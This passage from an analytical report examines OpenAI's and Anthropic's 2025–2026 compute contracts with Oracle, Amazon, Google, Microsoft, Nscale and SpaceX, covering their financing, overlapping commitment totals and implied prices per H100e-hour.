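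| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared by early 2026, no completion date |

Shackelford's delivery date depends on whether delivery means the first chips or a fully running building. In December 2025 the first building was due to enter service in the second half of 2026, according to W.Media's *Vantage Data Centers breaks ground on data center campus in Texas* (2025). In July 2026 Epoch AI projected that the first building would not be fully running until August 2027, and the tenth and last until November 2028. Epoch AI took the construction dates from state filings and added six months to each for installation and other work. Oracle can hand over racks hall by hall, so it could deliver some chips this winter even if Epoch AI's date for the whole building is right.

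Plans can also change after construction begins. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put the added capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took on the adjacent 900-megawatt site with Crusoe. Local opposition is another obstacle, especially in Michigan, and Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centers.

OpenAI needs chips sooner than the large campuses can supply them. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that in September 2026 both companies were looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because the gigawatt projects were behind. A 30-megawatt site has less than a third of the capacity of one Abilene building. Both companies have many gigawatts under contract, so their interest in such small sites suggests that they are very short of chips now.

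### Oracle's borrowing

Oracle's existing business does not earn enough to pay for the construction. In the year to May 2026, its operations brought in $32.0 billion of cash, according to *Oracle, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors). Oracle spent $55.66 billion on capital projects, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), compared with the about $35 billion it had forecast in September 2025. Its free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was minus $23.7 billion. It had been close to zero a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026).

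Oracle has raised the difference from investors. SiliconANGLE reported in June 2026 that Oracle had raised $43 billion of debt and planned to raise another $40 billion from lenders and shareholders. Oracle then sold $20 billion of new stock over the summer, according to Oracle (2026). Its debt has reached $135 billion, by Dubitsky's count.

Dubitsky argues that Oracle deserves a far lower credit rating than it has. The rating agency S&P lowered Oracle's rating in July 2026 to BBB-, one step above junk. By November, insuring Oracle's debt against default cost about 3 percent of the insured sum per year, up from less than 0.6 percent a year earlier. Some bondholders are suing Oracle, alleging that it hid the risk created by its dependence on OpenAI. *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that a Manhattan judge has refused to dismiss the case. The ruling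 allows the case to proceed but does not settle whether the bondholders are right.

On November 20, 2026, Oracle announced that it had "secured all the funding we need" for the OpenAI contract. It had just completed a $20 billion sale of debt and equity, which it called its final capital raise (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded and pre-empts media reports*). Oracle added that vendor financing was in place, that any further talks with vendors were only "additional options", and that reports to the contrary would be wrong.

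If the statement is accurate, OpenAI no longer faces one major risk, that Oracle would run out of money before finishing the sites. The statement does not address whether OpenAI can pay. Oracle expects its free cash flow to stay negative until December 2027, when the second half of its 2028 fiscal year begins. If OpenAI were late with large payments before then, Oracle might have to raise money again.

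### OpenAI's other suppliers

OpenAI has signed with many other companies since early 2025. One of the most recent is TensorWave, a neocloud that uses only AMD chips (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity*). In August 2026, OpenAI also leased a campus from SoftBank's energy company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*).

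| Supplier and date | Capacity | Value | Term | Chips | Delivery | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, March to September 2025 | Undisclosed | Up to $22.4 billion over three contracts | Four to six years | Nvidia | Partly delivered, share undisclosed | Filings |
| Google, mid-2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | In use, amount undisclosed | Press reports |
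| Amazon, November 2025 | Hundreds of thousands of GPUs | $38 billion | Seven years | Nvidia GB200 and GB300 | Began at signing, all due by end of 2026 | Company statement |
| Cerebras, January 2026 | 750 MW | More than $10 billion | Through 2028 | Cerebras | In stages through 2028 | Company statement, value from press reports |
| Amazon expansion, February 2026 | About 2 GW | $100 billion more | Eight years | Trainium | In stages, newest chips from 2027 | Company statement |
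| SB Energy, August 2026 | 10 GW | – | – | – | Campus lease | Press report |
| TensorWave, November 2026 | 457 MW | Undisclosed | Six years | AMD MI455X | First half of 2027 to early 2028 | Company statement |

The Amazon expansion looks much cheaper than Oracle's contract. If the $100 billion pays only for the 2 gigawatts of Trainium, and all of it runs for eight years, the price is $6.25 billion per gigawatt-year, less than half of Oracle's. Amazon designs Trainium itself and so avoids Nvidia's profit margin. But the announcement did not tie the $100 billion exactly to the 2 gigawatts, and if the chips come online gradually, OpenAI would pay more for each gigawatt-year it receives.

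### Why the totals overstate what OpenAI can use

Press tallies of OpenAI's commitments have ranged from about $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion. These totals are a poor guide to how much compute OpenAI will have in the next year or two, partly because they mix agreements of very different strength. Nvidia's 10-gigawatt agreement of September 2025 began as a letter of intent, in which companies describe a plan before they agree on binding terms. OpenAI's July 2025 agreement with Oracle was for "up to" 4.5 gigawatts, and the CoreWeave filings also give maximum amounts. The Azure commitment has no published schedule. An option to expand, like the one OpenAI seems to have had at Abilene, adds no compute if the customer doesn't use it.

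Some chips also fall under more than one agreement. TensorWave's 457 megawatts are part of OpenAI's 6-gigawatt agreement with AMD, so adding the two figures counts those megawatts twice. The 7 gigawatts that OpenAI and its partners announced for Stargate in September 2025 already included projects with CoreWeave, according to Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025). Nvidia's 10 gigawatts may include the Nvidia chips at Oracle's sites. The dollar figures overlap too. Stargate's $500 billion is the cost of building data centers, while Oracle's $300 billion is what OpenAI pays to use some of them, and Oracle will use much of that rent to recover the building costs.

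Even the firm contracts are mostly for later years. The sites Epoch AI has tracked take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to their first gigawatt. Oracle will own the chips at five sites, which are planned to total roughly 8 gigawatts. Only about 0.9 gigawatts of that, three-quarters of Abilene, had clearly reached OpenAI by September 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the New Mexico campus will hold the equivalent of 5.1 million H100 chips, five times Abilene's computing power, but not until the last quarter of 2028.

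### Can OpenAI pay?

When the Oracle contract became public, OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion a year, and the contract would cost six times that a year. TechSpot reported that OpenAI did not expect a profit until 2029 and might lose $44 billion before then. Dubitsky estimates that about 45 percent of Oracle's $664 billion of contracted future revenue depends on OpenAI, and argues that OpenAI is in effect renting Oracle's credit rating. Lenders who would not trust OpenAI with such sums lend the money to Oracle, which then depends on OpenAI's payments to repay it.

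OpenAI's defenders can point to its fast revenue growth. Its annualised revenue passed $20 billion by the end of 2025, according to Friar. At the rate of one recent quarter, it already pays Microsoft about $40 billion a year. It would owe Oracle $60 billion a year on top of its payments to Microsoft, Amazon and other suppliers.

Staged delivery also gives OpenAI time. If it pays only for capacity it has received, the first gigawatt costs it about $13 billion a year, and those chips can serve customers or train new models before the next gigawatt arrives. CreditSights' *Oracle 2025 Analyst Meeting* calculated that Oracle's targets implied cloud infrastructure growth of 126 percent in the fiscal year starting June 2027, as payments under the contract increase. If the sites finish in late 2028, as Epoch AI projects, OpenAI would first owe the full $60 billion for 2029. Oracle may well build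 faster. Last summer it delivered 850 megawatts to all its customers in a little over three months, and at that pace it could supply 4.5 gigawatts in under a year and a half if all the capacity went to OpenAI.

Oracle has some protection if OpenAI fails to pay, because it can rent the chips to someone else. Magouyrk said in September 2026 that Oracle had renewed or resold all the GPU capacity up for renewal that quarter at prices 20 percent higher, although most of the chips were at least four years old. The Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler sees little near-term contract risk for OpenAI's large cloud suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026). He thinks companies that depend on expensive financing and on continued demand for rented chips would be more exposed if the shortage eased. Both judgments apply to Oracle, a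 large cloud company that has borrowed heavily to build for one customer. In a shortage it could easily find tenants for a few thousand old GPUs, but it would struggle to fill 4.5 gigawatts at once, especially if demand for AI had fallen.

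## Anthropic's contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It has had to disclose contract terms that OpenAI has kept private, because it held its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26 and amended it on November 2 and November 10. In *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, Sean (2026) calculates from the first amendment that Anthropic had promised the three companies at least $276.2 billion, about 31 percent of its total compute and infrastructure commitments.

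Investors can see the dollar amounts but few details about the chips. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with the October document and blacked out the price of each pod of chips and the units of capacity behind Amazon's funding. The contracts Rijo lists include financing agreements and a chip lease but no cloud agreement, so the public knows the cloud terms only from Anthropic's summaries.

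### Amazon: Project Rainier and the 2026 expansion

Amazon's best-known site for Anthropic is Project Rainier, a campus in Indiana. At the end of 2025 it had about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, or about 470,000 H100e. Amazon owns the campus, so a table of chip owners lists all of these chips under Amazon, but Anthropic probably uses all or nearly all of them. They count toward Anthropic's accessible compute, except for any that run Claude for Amazon's own customers on Bedrock.

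In April 2026 Anthropic committed to use more than $100 billion of AWS services over ten years (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The filing gives a minimum of $110.0 billion from May 2026 to April 2036. In May, Anthropic (2026) described the new capacity as "up to five gigawatts" and called AWS its primary cloud provider and training partner.

The $110 billion is the minimum Anthropic must spend and the 5 gigawatts is the maximum capacity, so dividing one by the other does not give a reliable price. The result is $2.2 billion per gigawatt-year, about a third of the $6.25 billion implied by OpenAI's Trainium deal and a sixth of Oracle's price. Amazon is unlikely to rent out its chips for so little. At OpenAI's price, $110 billion would pay for 17.6 gigawatt-years, or about 1.8 gigawatts for the whole decade. Anthropic would have to spend far more than its minimum to use all 5 gigawatts for long.

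### Google: up to a million TPUs, then several gigawatts

In October 2025 Anthropic and Google agreed on up to a million TPUs and over a gigawatt of capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A million TPUv7s would equal about 2.3 million H100e, nearly five times what Rainier held in December 2025. But a million is the maximum, and Google also rents out older TPUs, which equal fewer H100e each.

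A second agreement followed on April 6, 2026, with Google and Broadcom, the chip company that helps Google develop its TPUs. The announcement gave no dollar figure, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic put the capacity at 5 gigawatts in its May statement, but InterCapital, an investment firm, puts it at about 3.5 gigawatts, supplied through Broadcom between 2027 and 2031. Both figures could be right if Google provides the other 1.5 gigawatts another way, but that is a guess.

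The filing shows that Anthropic signed the Google contract in March 2026, before the April announcement, and amended it several times through October, as Sean reports. The minimum rose from $114.5 billion in the October filing to $121.3 billion a week later, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic also expects to use more TPUs between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion, which it leaves out of its table of obligations.

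Anthropic still calls AWS its "primary" cloud, but Google has the larger contract. Bishop (2026), in *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?*, found that more of Anthropic's money will go to Google's chips (TPUs) and to SpaceX than to Amazon or Microsoft. Some of the TPU spending will not go through Google's cloud, because Anthropic also leases chips directly from Broadcom.

### Microsoft and the smaller suppliers

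Anthropic's contract with Microsoft came last of the three. On November 18, 2025, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure services, and by the time of the filing the minimum had risen to $44.9 billion. The commitment runs from November 2026, a year after the announcement, to June 2033. Estimates of Anthropic's computing power in late 2025 that included the $30 billion therefore probably counted chips that Microsoft had not yet provided.

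Microsoft rents some of its GPU capacity from other companies, and in late October it told investors that some of this capacity was arriving later than planned, according to Sean. Anthropic's access to chips under its Microsoft contract may also depend on a neocloud it has no agreement with, and on that neocloud's lenders.

Anthropic also rents directly from neoclouds. According to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), CoreWeave has announced an agreement with Anthropic in press releases and an investor presentation, but neither company includes it in its formal filings. The size of the deal is therefore unknown.

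More is public about Anthropic's deal with Nscale, a British neocloud. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*, reports that Anthropic will spend $45 billion over six years on capacity at a campus in West Virginia. The capacity is 460 megawatts, so the price is about $16.3 billion per gigawatt-year, roughly a fifth more than OpenAI's contract with Oracle implies. Nscale's chips may be newer than Oracle's, in which case Anthropic could still be paying less per unit of computing power.

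Nscale is a much riskier supplier than the three large clouds. By Cape Fear Advisors' count, the contract's yearly value is about 23 times Nscale's revenue, so Nscale needs outside financing to build the campus. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the filing requires Nscale to use "best efforts" to obtain it. On November 19 the industry analyst Nick Patience wrote that Nscale had yet to find the financing on which up to $44.6 billion of the deal depends. Lambda, another neocloud, had missed a deadline to lease its site, so Anthropic could cancel a $34.9 billion contract.

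### What Anthropic owes, and when it can leave

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft the minimums in their contracts whether or not it uses the capacity. The table gives the terms as Sean reports them, with each minimum spread evenly over the length of its contract.

| Supplier | Signed | Minimum | Period | Average per year | If Anthropic uses less or wants to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
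| Google | March 2026, amended through October | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Pays the shortfall |
| Amazon | April 2026 | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Pays the shortfall; can cancel only for a serious breach that Amazon fails to correct |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | Can cancel only for Microsoft's breach, or for blocks of capacity Microsoft has not delivered |

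If Anthropic spends less than it promised with Google or Amazon, it owes a "true-up", a payment that covers the difference. For example, if Anthropic had promised $10 billion and used $7 billion of services, it would owe another $3 billion. A yearly true-up would make Anthropic pay for a single slow year, while one at the end of the contract would let it make up the shortfall in later years.

The averages probably overstate the early payments, because Anthropic pays as the suppliers deliver capacity. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the filing's table of long-term obligations, which also covers some other suppliers, shows $29.2 billion for 2027 and $44.4 billion for 2028.

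If Microsoft is late delivering a block of computing capacity, Anthropic can cancel it and avoid the bill, but it still lacks the chips. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic usually buys compute 12 to 18 months before it needs it, so replacing that capacity on normal terms could take more than a year.

Anthropic can fill such gaps faster by paying more for short-term compute. In the third quarter of 2026 it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, about half of its compute bill for the quarter. This compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable long-term capacity, according to the amendment, as quoted by Rijo. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous one. It attributed the loss mainly to the short-term compute and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations.

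The opposite risk is that Anthropic will have more capacity than its customers want. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use. Many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, but it now owes the three clouds at least 25 times as much. It has tried to narrow the gap by offering lower prices to companies that sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum.

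Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its purchases around a growth forecast near the 10th percentile, meaning that it expects growth to exceed the forecast about nine times in ten. EconoTimes reports that he described a choice between losing customers to competitors for lack of chips and owing more than the company earns. The plan is cautious only if the forecast is accurate, and forecasts of demand for AI have been badly wrong before. Global Data Center Hub notes that Anthropic has underestimated its own needs in the past.

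Anthropic has enough money to meet its commitments for at least the next year. It had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, against $69.8 billion of commitments falling due over the following twelve months. The IPO then raised about $81.3 billion, according to Patience. Anthropic's ability to pay in later years depends much more on growth. EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion falls due before the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

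### Why the published totals differ

In the autumn of 2026, the press published totals for Anthropic's commitments that ranged from under $400 billion to over $900 billion. Anthropic kept signing contracts during those months, but the totals differ mostly because writers counted different things. Pau's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, for example, counts the deals Anthropic made over 11 months rather than what it owed on a given day.

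| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $389.9 billion | Kahn, October 26 | October minimums to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, plus SpaceX |
| $475 billion | Kahn, October 26 | The same, plus cloud deals with smaller suppliers such as Nscale and Lambda |
| $517 billion | Pau | Deals made in eleven months with SpaceX, Google and others |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini, October 26 | $417 billion of contracts, plus $125–150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 |
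| $750 billion | Kahn, October 26 | The $475 billion, plus chip leases |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo, from the November 2 amendment | Purchase commitments and leases, including conditional ones |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes, from the November 10 amendment | The same, updated |

The smallest total, $389.9 billion, is the sum of the October minimums of $114.5 billion, $110.0 billion and $44.9 billion, plus up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX. In the November figures, the three cloud providers and SpaceX account for about $397 billion of the $895.4 billion. The other $499 billion or so is for smaller suppliers and for leases of chips and data centers, many of which have not yet begun.

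The $417 billion is more likely a total of many contracts, most of them signed in 2026, than a single deal. Forlini describes it as one deal with various providers, signed on December 31, 2025, but that date cannot be right. At the end of 2025, all of Anthropic's purchase commitments came to $54.6 billion and its leases that had not yet begun to $50.2 billion, according to Global Data Center Hub. Anthropic signed the Google contract in March 2026 and the Amazon one in April. December 31 was the last day of the company's latest audited year, so the date may come from a heading in its accounts.

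That total probably leaves out much of the leasing. By the end of June, purchase commitments had reached $265.6 billion and leases not yet begun had reached $321.4 billion. These add up to $587 billion, although the filing's categories overlap and cannot simply be summed. Forlini's figure is lower than this, even after adding the later TPU capacity.

These overlaps also make it hard to tell whether the November total of $895.4 billion includes the $125–150 billion of later TPU capacity. Without that capacity, the June figures plus about $245 billion of agreements made or amended since then come to $832 billion. This is only about $63 billion less than the November total, which suggests that Anthropic left the later TPUs out. If so, its planned spending is already above $1 trillion.

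About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or 24 percent, is not firm. It is for arrangements that can already be terminated, or that cannot begin until a supplier secures financing, facilities or permits. The arrangements with Nscale and Lambda are examples. Cape Fear Advisors found that only $4.3 billion of this conditional spending is due by September 2027, so cancellations would barely reduce Anthropic's near-term bills. They would mainly reduce the computing power it expects from 2028 onward.

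These totals don't convert directly into computing power. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts for 2025 and 5 gigawatts for 2026, and expects it to pass 15 gigawatts in 2028. If these figures are roughly right, Anthropic's 2026 capacity is less than a third of what it is planning for 2028.

### Suppliers that compete with their customer

Besides renting chips to Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in the company (Fortune, 2026). They also sell Claude to their own cloud customers, use it themselves, and develop AI products that compete with it. Anthropic calls the relationship "multifaceted and complex" in the filing, according to Forlini.

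Anthropic names two main dangers. Suppliers that need chips for their own AI products could "prioritize their own compute needs". They could also use what they learn about Anthropic's business and compute requirements in their own strategies. For example, a large order for tightly connected chips could let Google estimate when Anthropic plans its next big training run.

The contracts protect the computing capacity Anthropic already has better than the capacity it is still waiting for. Once a supplier has handed over reserved capacity, it ordinarily cannot take it back for its own use. But the supplier decides which buildings to finish first and who gets the newest chips, and it can favor its own lab in those choices without openly breaking a contract. There is no public evidence that Amazon, Google or Microsoft has done this to Anthropic.

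The cloud companies also have influence over Anthropic because they resell Claude. Sales through their marketplaces made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). That is about $7.8 billion in six months. If Anthropic fell out with one of these companies, it could lose customers as well as access to chips.

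Amazon and Google influence Anthropic mostly through chips and sales, because their shares give them limited control. The filing describes a class of nonvoting stock held mainly by "strategic business partners", and Cape Fear Advisors reports that both companies' holdings are in this class. Amazon may own at most 12 percent of Anthropic and Google at most 14.99 percent.

Having three such suppliers arguably makes Anthropic stronger. If Google charges too much for the next block of capacity, Anthropic can turn to Amazon or Microsoft, because its software can run Claude on each company's chips. OpenAI had no such choice while Azure was its only cloud. Each supplier also has reasons to help Anthropic grow, since it owns Anthropic shares, earns money from selling Claude, and would rather not lose the contract to a rival cloud. Amazon would not want to lose its $110 billion contract, which by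 Sean's count is about 19 percent of all the business AWS has signed but not yet delivered.

The contracts look small compared with the suppliers' total revenue. Cape Fear Advisors puts their yearly value at 4.1 percent of revenue for Google's parent company, Alphabet, 2.1 percent for Microsoft and 1.5 percent for Amazon. Each supplier could survive losing Anthropic, which would struggle to replace any of them within a year. Patience thinks that using several suppliers protects Anthropic but also gives the large clouds, which own most of the capacity, considerable influence over its costs.

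Competition between suppliers helps Anthropic most before it signs contracts. Once it has signed, it must pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft minimums that total about $34 billion a year on average, and it cannot move that spending to whichever supplier is cheapest. If demand fell, it would still have to pay all three for chips it wasn't using.

Anthropic is also bargaining during a shortage. A survey by the research firm Futurum in November 2026 found that limits on use had slowed or blocked work at 62 percent of companies using Claude in the previous 30 days, compared with 37 percent for ChatGPT and 32 percent for Gemini, according to Patience. Some of those limits are terms of cheaper plans, but the difference suggests that Anthropic is shorter of chips than its competitors. A company short of chips can't easily reject an expensive offer, and in 2026 Anthropic accepted some of the most expensive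 capacity on the market.

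## Anthropic and SpaceX: renting a competitor's cluster at short notice

In 2026 Anthropic quickly rented a large amount of computing capacity from SpaceX, whose Grok chatbot competes with Anthropic's Claude. Once SpaceX has delivered everything Anthropic has ordered, Anthropic will pay it about $37 billion a year. That is more than the combined average yearly minimums in Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. But from early 2027 either company can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice.

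### A new user for Colossus 1

Elon Musk's company xAI built the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, for its own Grok models. SpaceX took over the site when it merged with xAI in February 2026. On May 6, Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that Anthropic would use all of the site's capacity, more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and 300 megawatts, within the month. SpaceX still owns the chips, so the cluster counts as Anthropic's only when computing power is tallied by user rather than by owner.

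Anthropic badly needed the chips. It had imposed strict limits on use and moved toward charging by usage, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). On the day of the announcement, it doubled the five-hour limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, for paying subscribers and stopped lowering them during busy hours.

SpaceX could spare the cluster because it had already moved its training to the newer Colossus 2, as Musk wrote in posts quoted in Willison's *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026). Colossus 1 was also poorly suited to training. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* cites an estimate by the investment bank Mirae Asset that the site had about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 of the much faster GB200s. In a synchronous training run, the faster chips must wait at each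 step for the slower ones to finish. xAI reportedly got only 11 percent of the cluster's theoretical computing power, while Meta and Google typically get 40 percent or more from theirs.

Inference avoids most of this problem, because separate groups of chips can answer separate requests at their own speeds. The mix of chips is probably only part of the explanation, since xAI could have trained on the 150,000 H100s alone. Grok may also have had too few users to keep the site busy.

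### What SpaceX filed and what Musk said

The price became public on May 20, when SpaceX filed for a stock-market listing. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice. The payments would total nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By then, according to Verdict, Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, had announced that the deal had grown to include part of Colossus 2.

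Musk described a much shorter commitment. On May 28 he called it a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that, and said SpaceX had "not committed to leasing Colossus for years", according to Reuters' *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*. He added that SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the chips back, and promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp". A few days later he wrote that the deal might end, or continue at a lower, equal or higher price, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

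SpaceX's final prospectus of June 12 largely reconciles the two accounts. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that the prospectus added that neither side could give notice during the first three months. With 90 days' notice after that, the shortest the deal could last was about 180 days, the figure Musk gave. The filing's $45 billion was what Anthropic would pay if neither side left before May 2029. In the first six months, Anthropic would owe at most $7.5 billion, a sixth of that total.

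Musk also claimed a right to reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison assumes that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm, and calls this a new kind of supply risk for Anthropic. Neither company's published summary of the terms mentions such a right. After the initial period, SpaceX doesn't need it, because it can give notice without a reason.

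### From $45 billion to $120.5 billion

Anthropic and SpaceX signed and amended several agreements between May and October 2026. In late September, Reuters saw a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus that valued the agreements at up to $84.5 billion, according to 龙's report on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光*. The public version, released a month later, put the value at $120.5 billion.

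| Terms as of | Most Anthropic would pay | Monthly fee at full delivery | Notice possible from | Earliest end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 20, 2026 | About $45 billion | $1.25 billion | Signing | 90 days after notice |
| June 12, 2026 | About $45 billion | $1.25 billion | About August 2026 | Early November 2026 |
| October 26, 2026, first agreement | $120.5 billion for both agreements | About $3.1 billion for both | January 2027 | Early April 2027 |
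| October 26, 2026, second agreement | (as above) | (as above) | March 2027 | End of May 2027 |

Anthropic expects the last of the capacity in December. The new terms also protect Anthropic for longer than the old ones did, because SpaceX can no longer give notice in 2026. But Anthropic can still avoid paying most of the $120.5 billion. It would pay at most $18.6 billion from December through May, about 15 percent of the total, and could owe nothing after that if it gave notice as early as possible.

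SpaceX's accounts show the payments growing. An unnamed "Customer B" accounted for 34.5 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.03 billion, up from 19.5 percent in the second quarter. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's source identified the customer as Anthropic. The third-quarter payments averaged $1.68 billion a month, which is between the June and October fees, as expected while SpaceX was still delivering chips.

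### Google's 110,000 GPUs

On June 5, SpaceX announced a similar agreement with Google, for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs at $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, or about $30 billion over the full term. *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (Babu, 2026) reports that SpaceX had until September 30 to deliver, with a month's grace. If it fell short, Google could cancel at once or keep the chips it had received and pay proportionally less. After December 31, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so the agreement could end as early as around the start of April 2027.

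Google, the world's largest owner of AI chips, did not have enough of them for Gemini Enterprise, its AI agent platform for businesses. It told reporters that it needed "bridge capacity" because demand for the platform had exceeded its expectations, according to The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute*.

Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, takes the reduced fee before October as a sign that SpaceX had not yet installed Google's chips when it signed, since an owner of idle chips would have charged full price immediately. Google could also have wanted a few months to test the machines and move its software. Either way, Google seems satisfied, because Musk said in late November that it wanted more compute (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*).

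### The price per hour

To compare these deals with others, one can divide the monthly fee by the computing power and by the 730 hours in an average month. The investment newsletter robonomics, in *SpaceX*, assumes that Colossus 1 has 30,000 GB200s rather than 20,000. Epoch AI counts a GB200 as 2.53 H100e, so the site has about 280,000 H100e. If Anthropic's original fee had paid for Colossus 1 alone, the price would have been:

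$1.25 billion ÷ (280,000 H100e × 730 hours) ≈ $6.10 per H100e-hour

That price is a ceiling, because the fee also covered part of Colossus 2. SpaceX's revised filing put the total at about 325,000 GPUs, which leaves roughly 95,000 for Colossus 2. If those are all GB200s, Anthropic was renting about 516,000 H100e, and the price falls to about $3.30. The split between the two sites doesn't change this result as long as the totals are 200,000 older chips and 125,000 GB200s.

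SpaceX has not announced which chips Google gets. If they are GB200s, Google's 110,000 GPUs would also come to about 280,000 H100e, at about $4.50 per H100e-hour. If they were H100s, Google would be paying about $11.50 an hour for each, so they are almost certainly newer.

| Contract or estimate | Price per H100e-hour |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract with Oracle, at Abilene's efficiency | About $1.20 |
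| Anthropic's average in 2024, estimated by Epoch AI | $1.50–2.50 |
| Colossus 1 at market rates, estimated by Mirae Asset in May 2026 | $2.30–2.70 |
| Anthropic and SpaceX, June 2026 terms | About $3.30 |
| GB200s on demand, 2026 list prices | $3.60–4.20 |
| Google and SpaceX | About $4.50 |

The Mirae Asset row is converted from the bank's forecast of $5 billion to $6 billion a year from Colossus 1, and robonomics found the list prices at CoreWeave and a smaller provider, Spheron. Anthropic was paying two to three times the rate implied by OpenAI's contract with Oracle, but slightly less than the list price for renting by the hour. Google paid a little more than list price.

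The size of the premium depends on what other options a company had. One that could wait for a multi-year contract to deliver would have saved a great deal, but one that needed hundreds of thousands of chips in May 2026 could not have rented them elsewhere at list price, because no cloud keeps that many free for hourly customers. Part of the difference also comes from a general rise in prices during the shortage, which would have made a new long-term contract more expensive too.

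The price of Anthropic's enlarged order is less certain. At $3.30 per H100e-hour, $3.1 billion a month would pay for about 1.3 million H100e. At Google's price, the same amount would pay for about 940,000. Both figures are close to the 1.02 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI can use at Abilene.

### Short-term compute and the third-quarter loss

Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, but its amended prospectus does not name the supplier. The company buys short-term compute when demand is high and plans to replace it with capacity under multi-year commitments as that capacity arrives.

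Most of the $5.0 billion was probably for SpaceX's chips. The agreements can run until 2029, but they commit Anthropic for only months at a time, so they fit the description of short-term compute. The totals also support this reading. If Customer B is Anthropic and none of SpaceX's capacity counts as short-term, then Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on other short-term compute and another $5.03 billion at SpaceX. Together, those amounts exceed its entire compute and infrastructure expense for the quarter, $9.86 billion, even before counting payments to Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Differences in when each company records a payment could explain a small gap, but not one that large. Cape Fear Advisors notes the match between the two $5 billion figures but does not treat it as proof.

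| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure expense | $5.6 billion | $9.86 billion |
| Compute expense per dollar of revenue | 48 cents | 58 cents |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

The loss also reflects $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations, which Rijo notes were non-cash. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, even after paying for the short-term compute.

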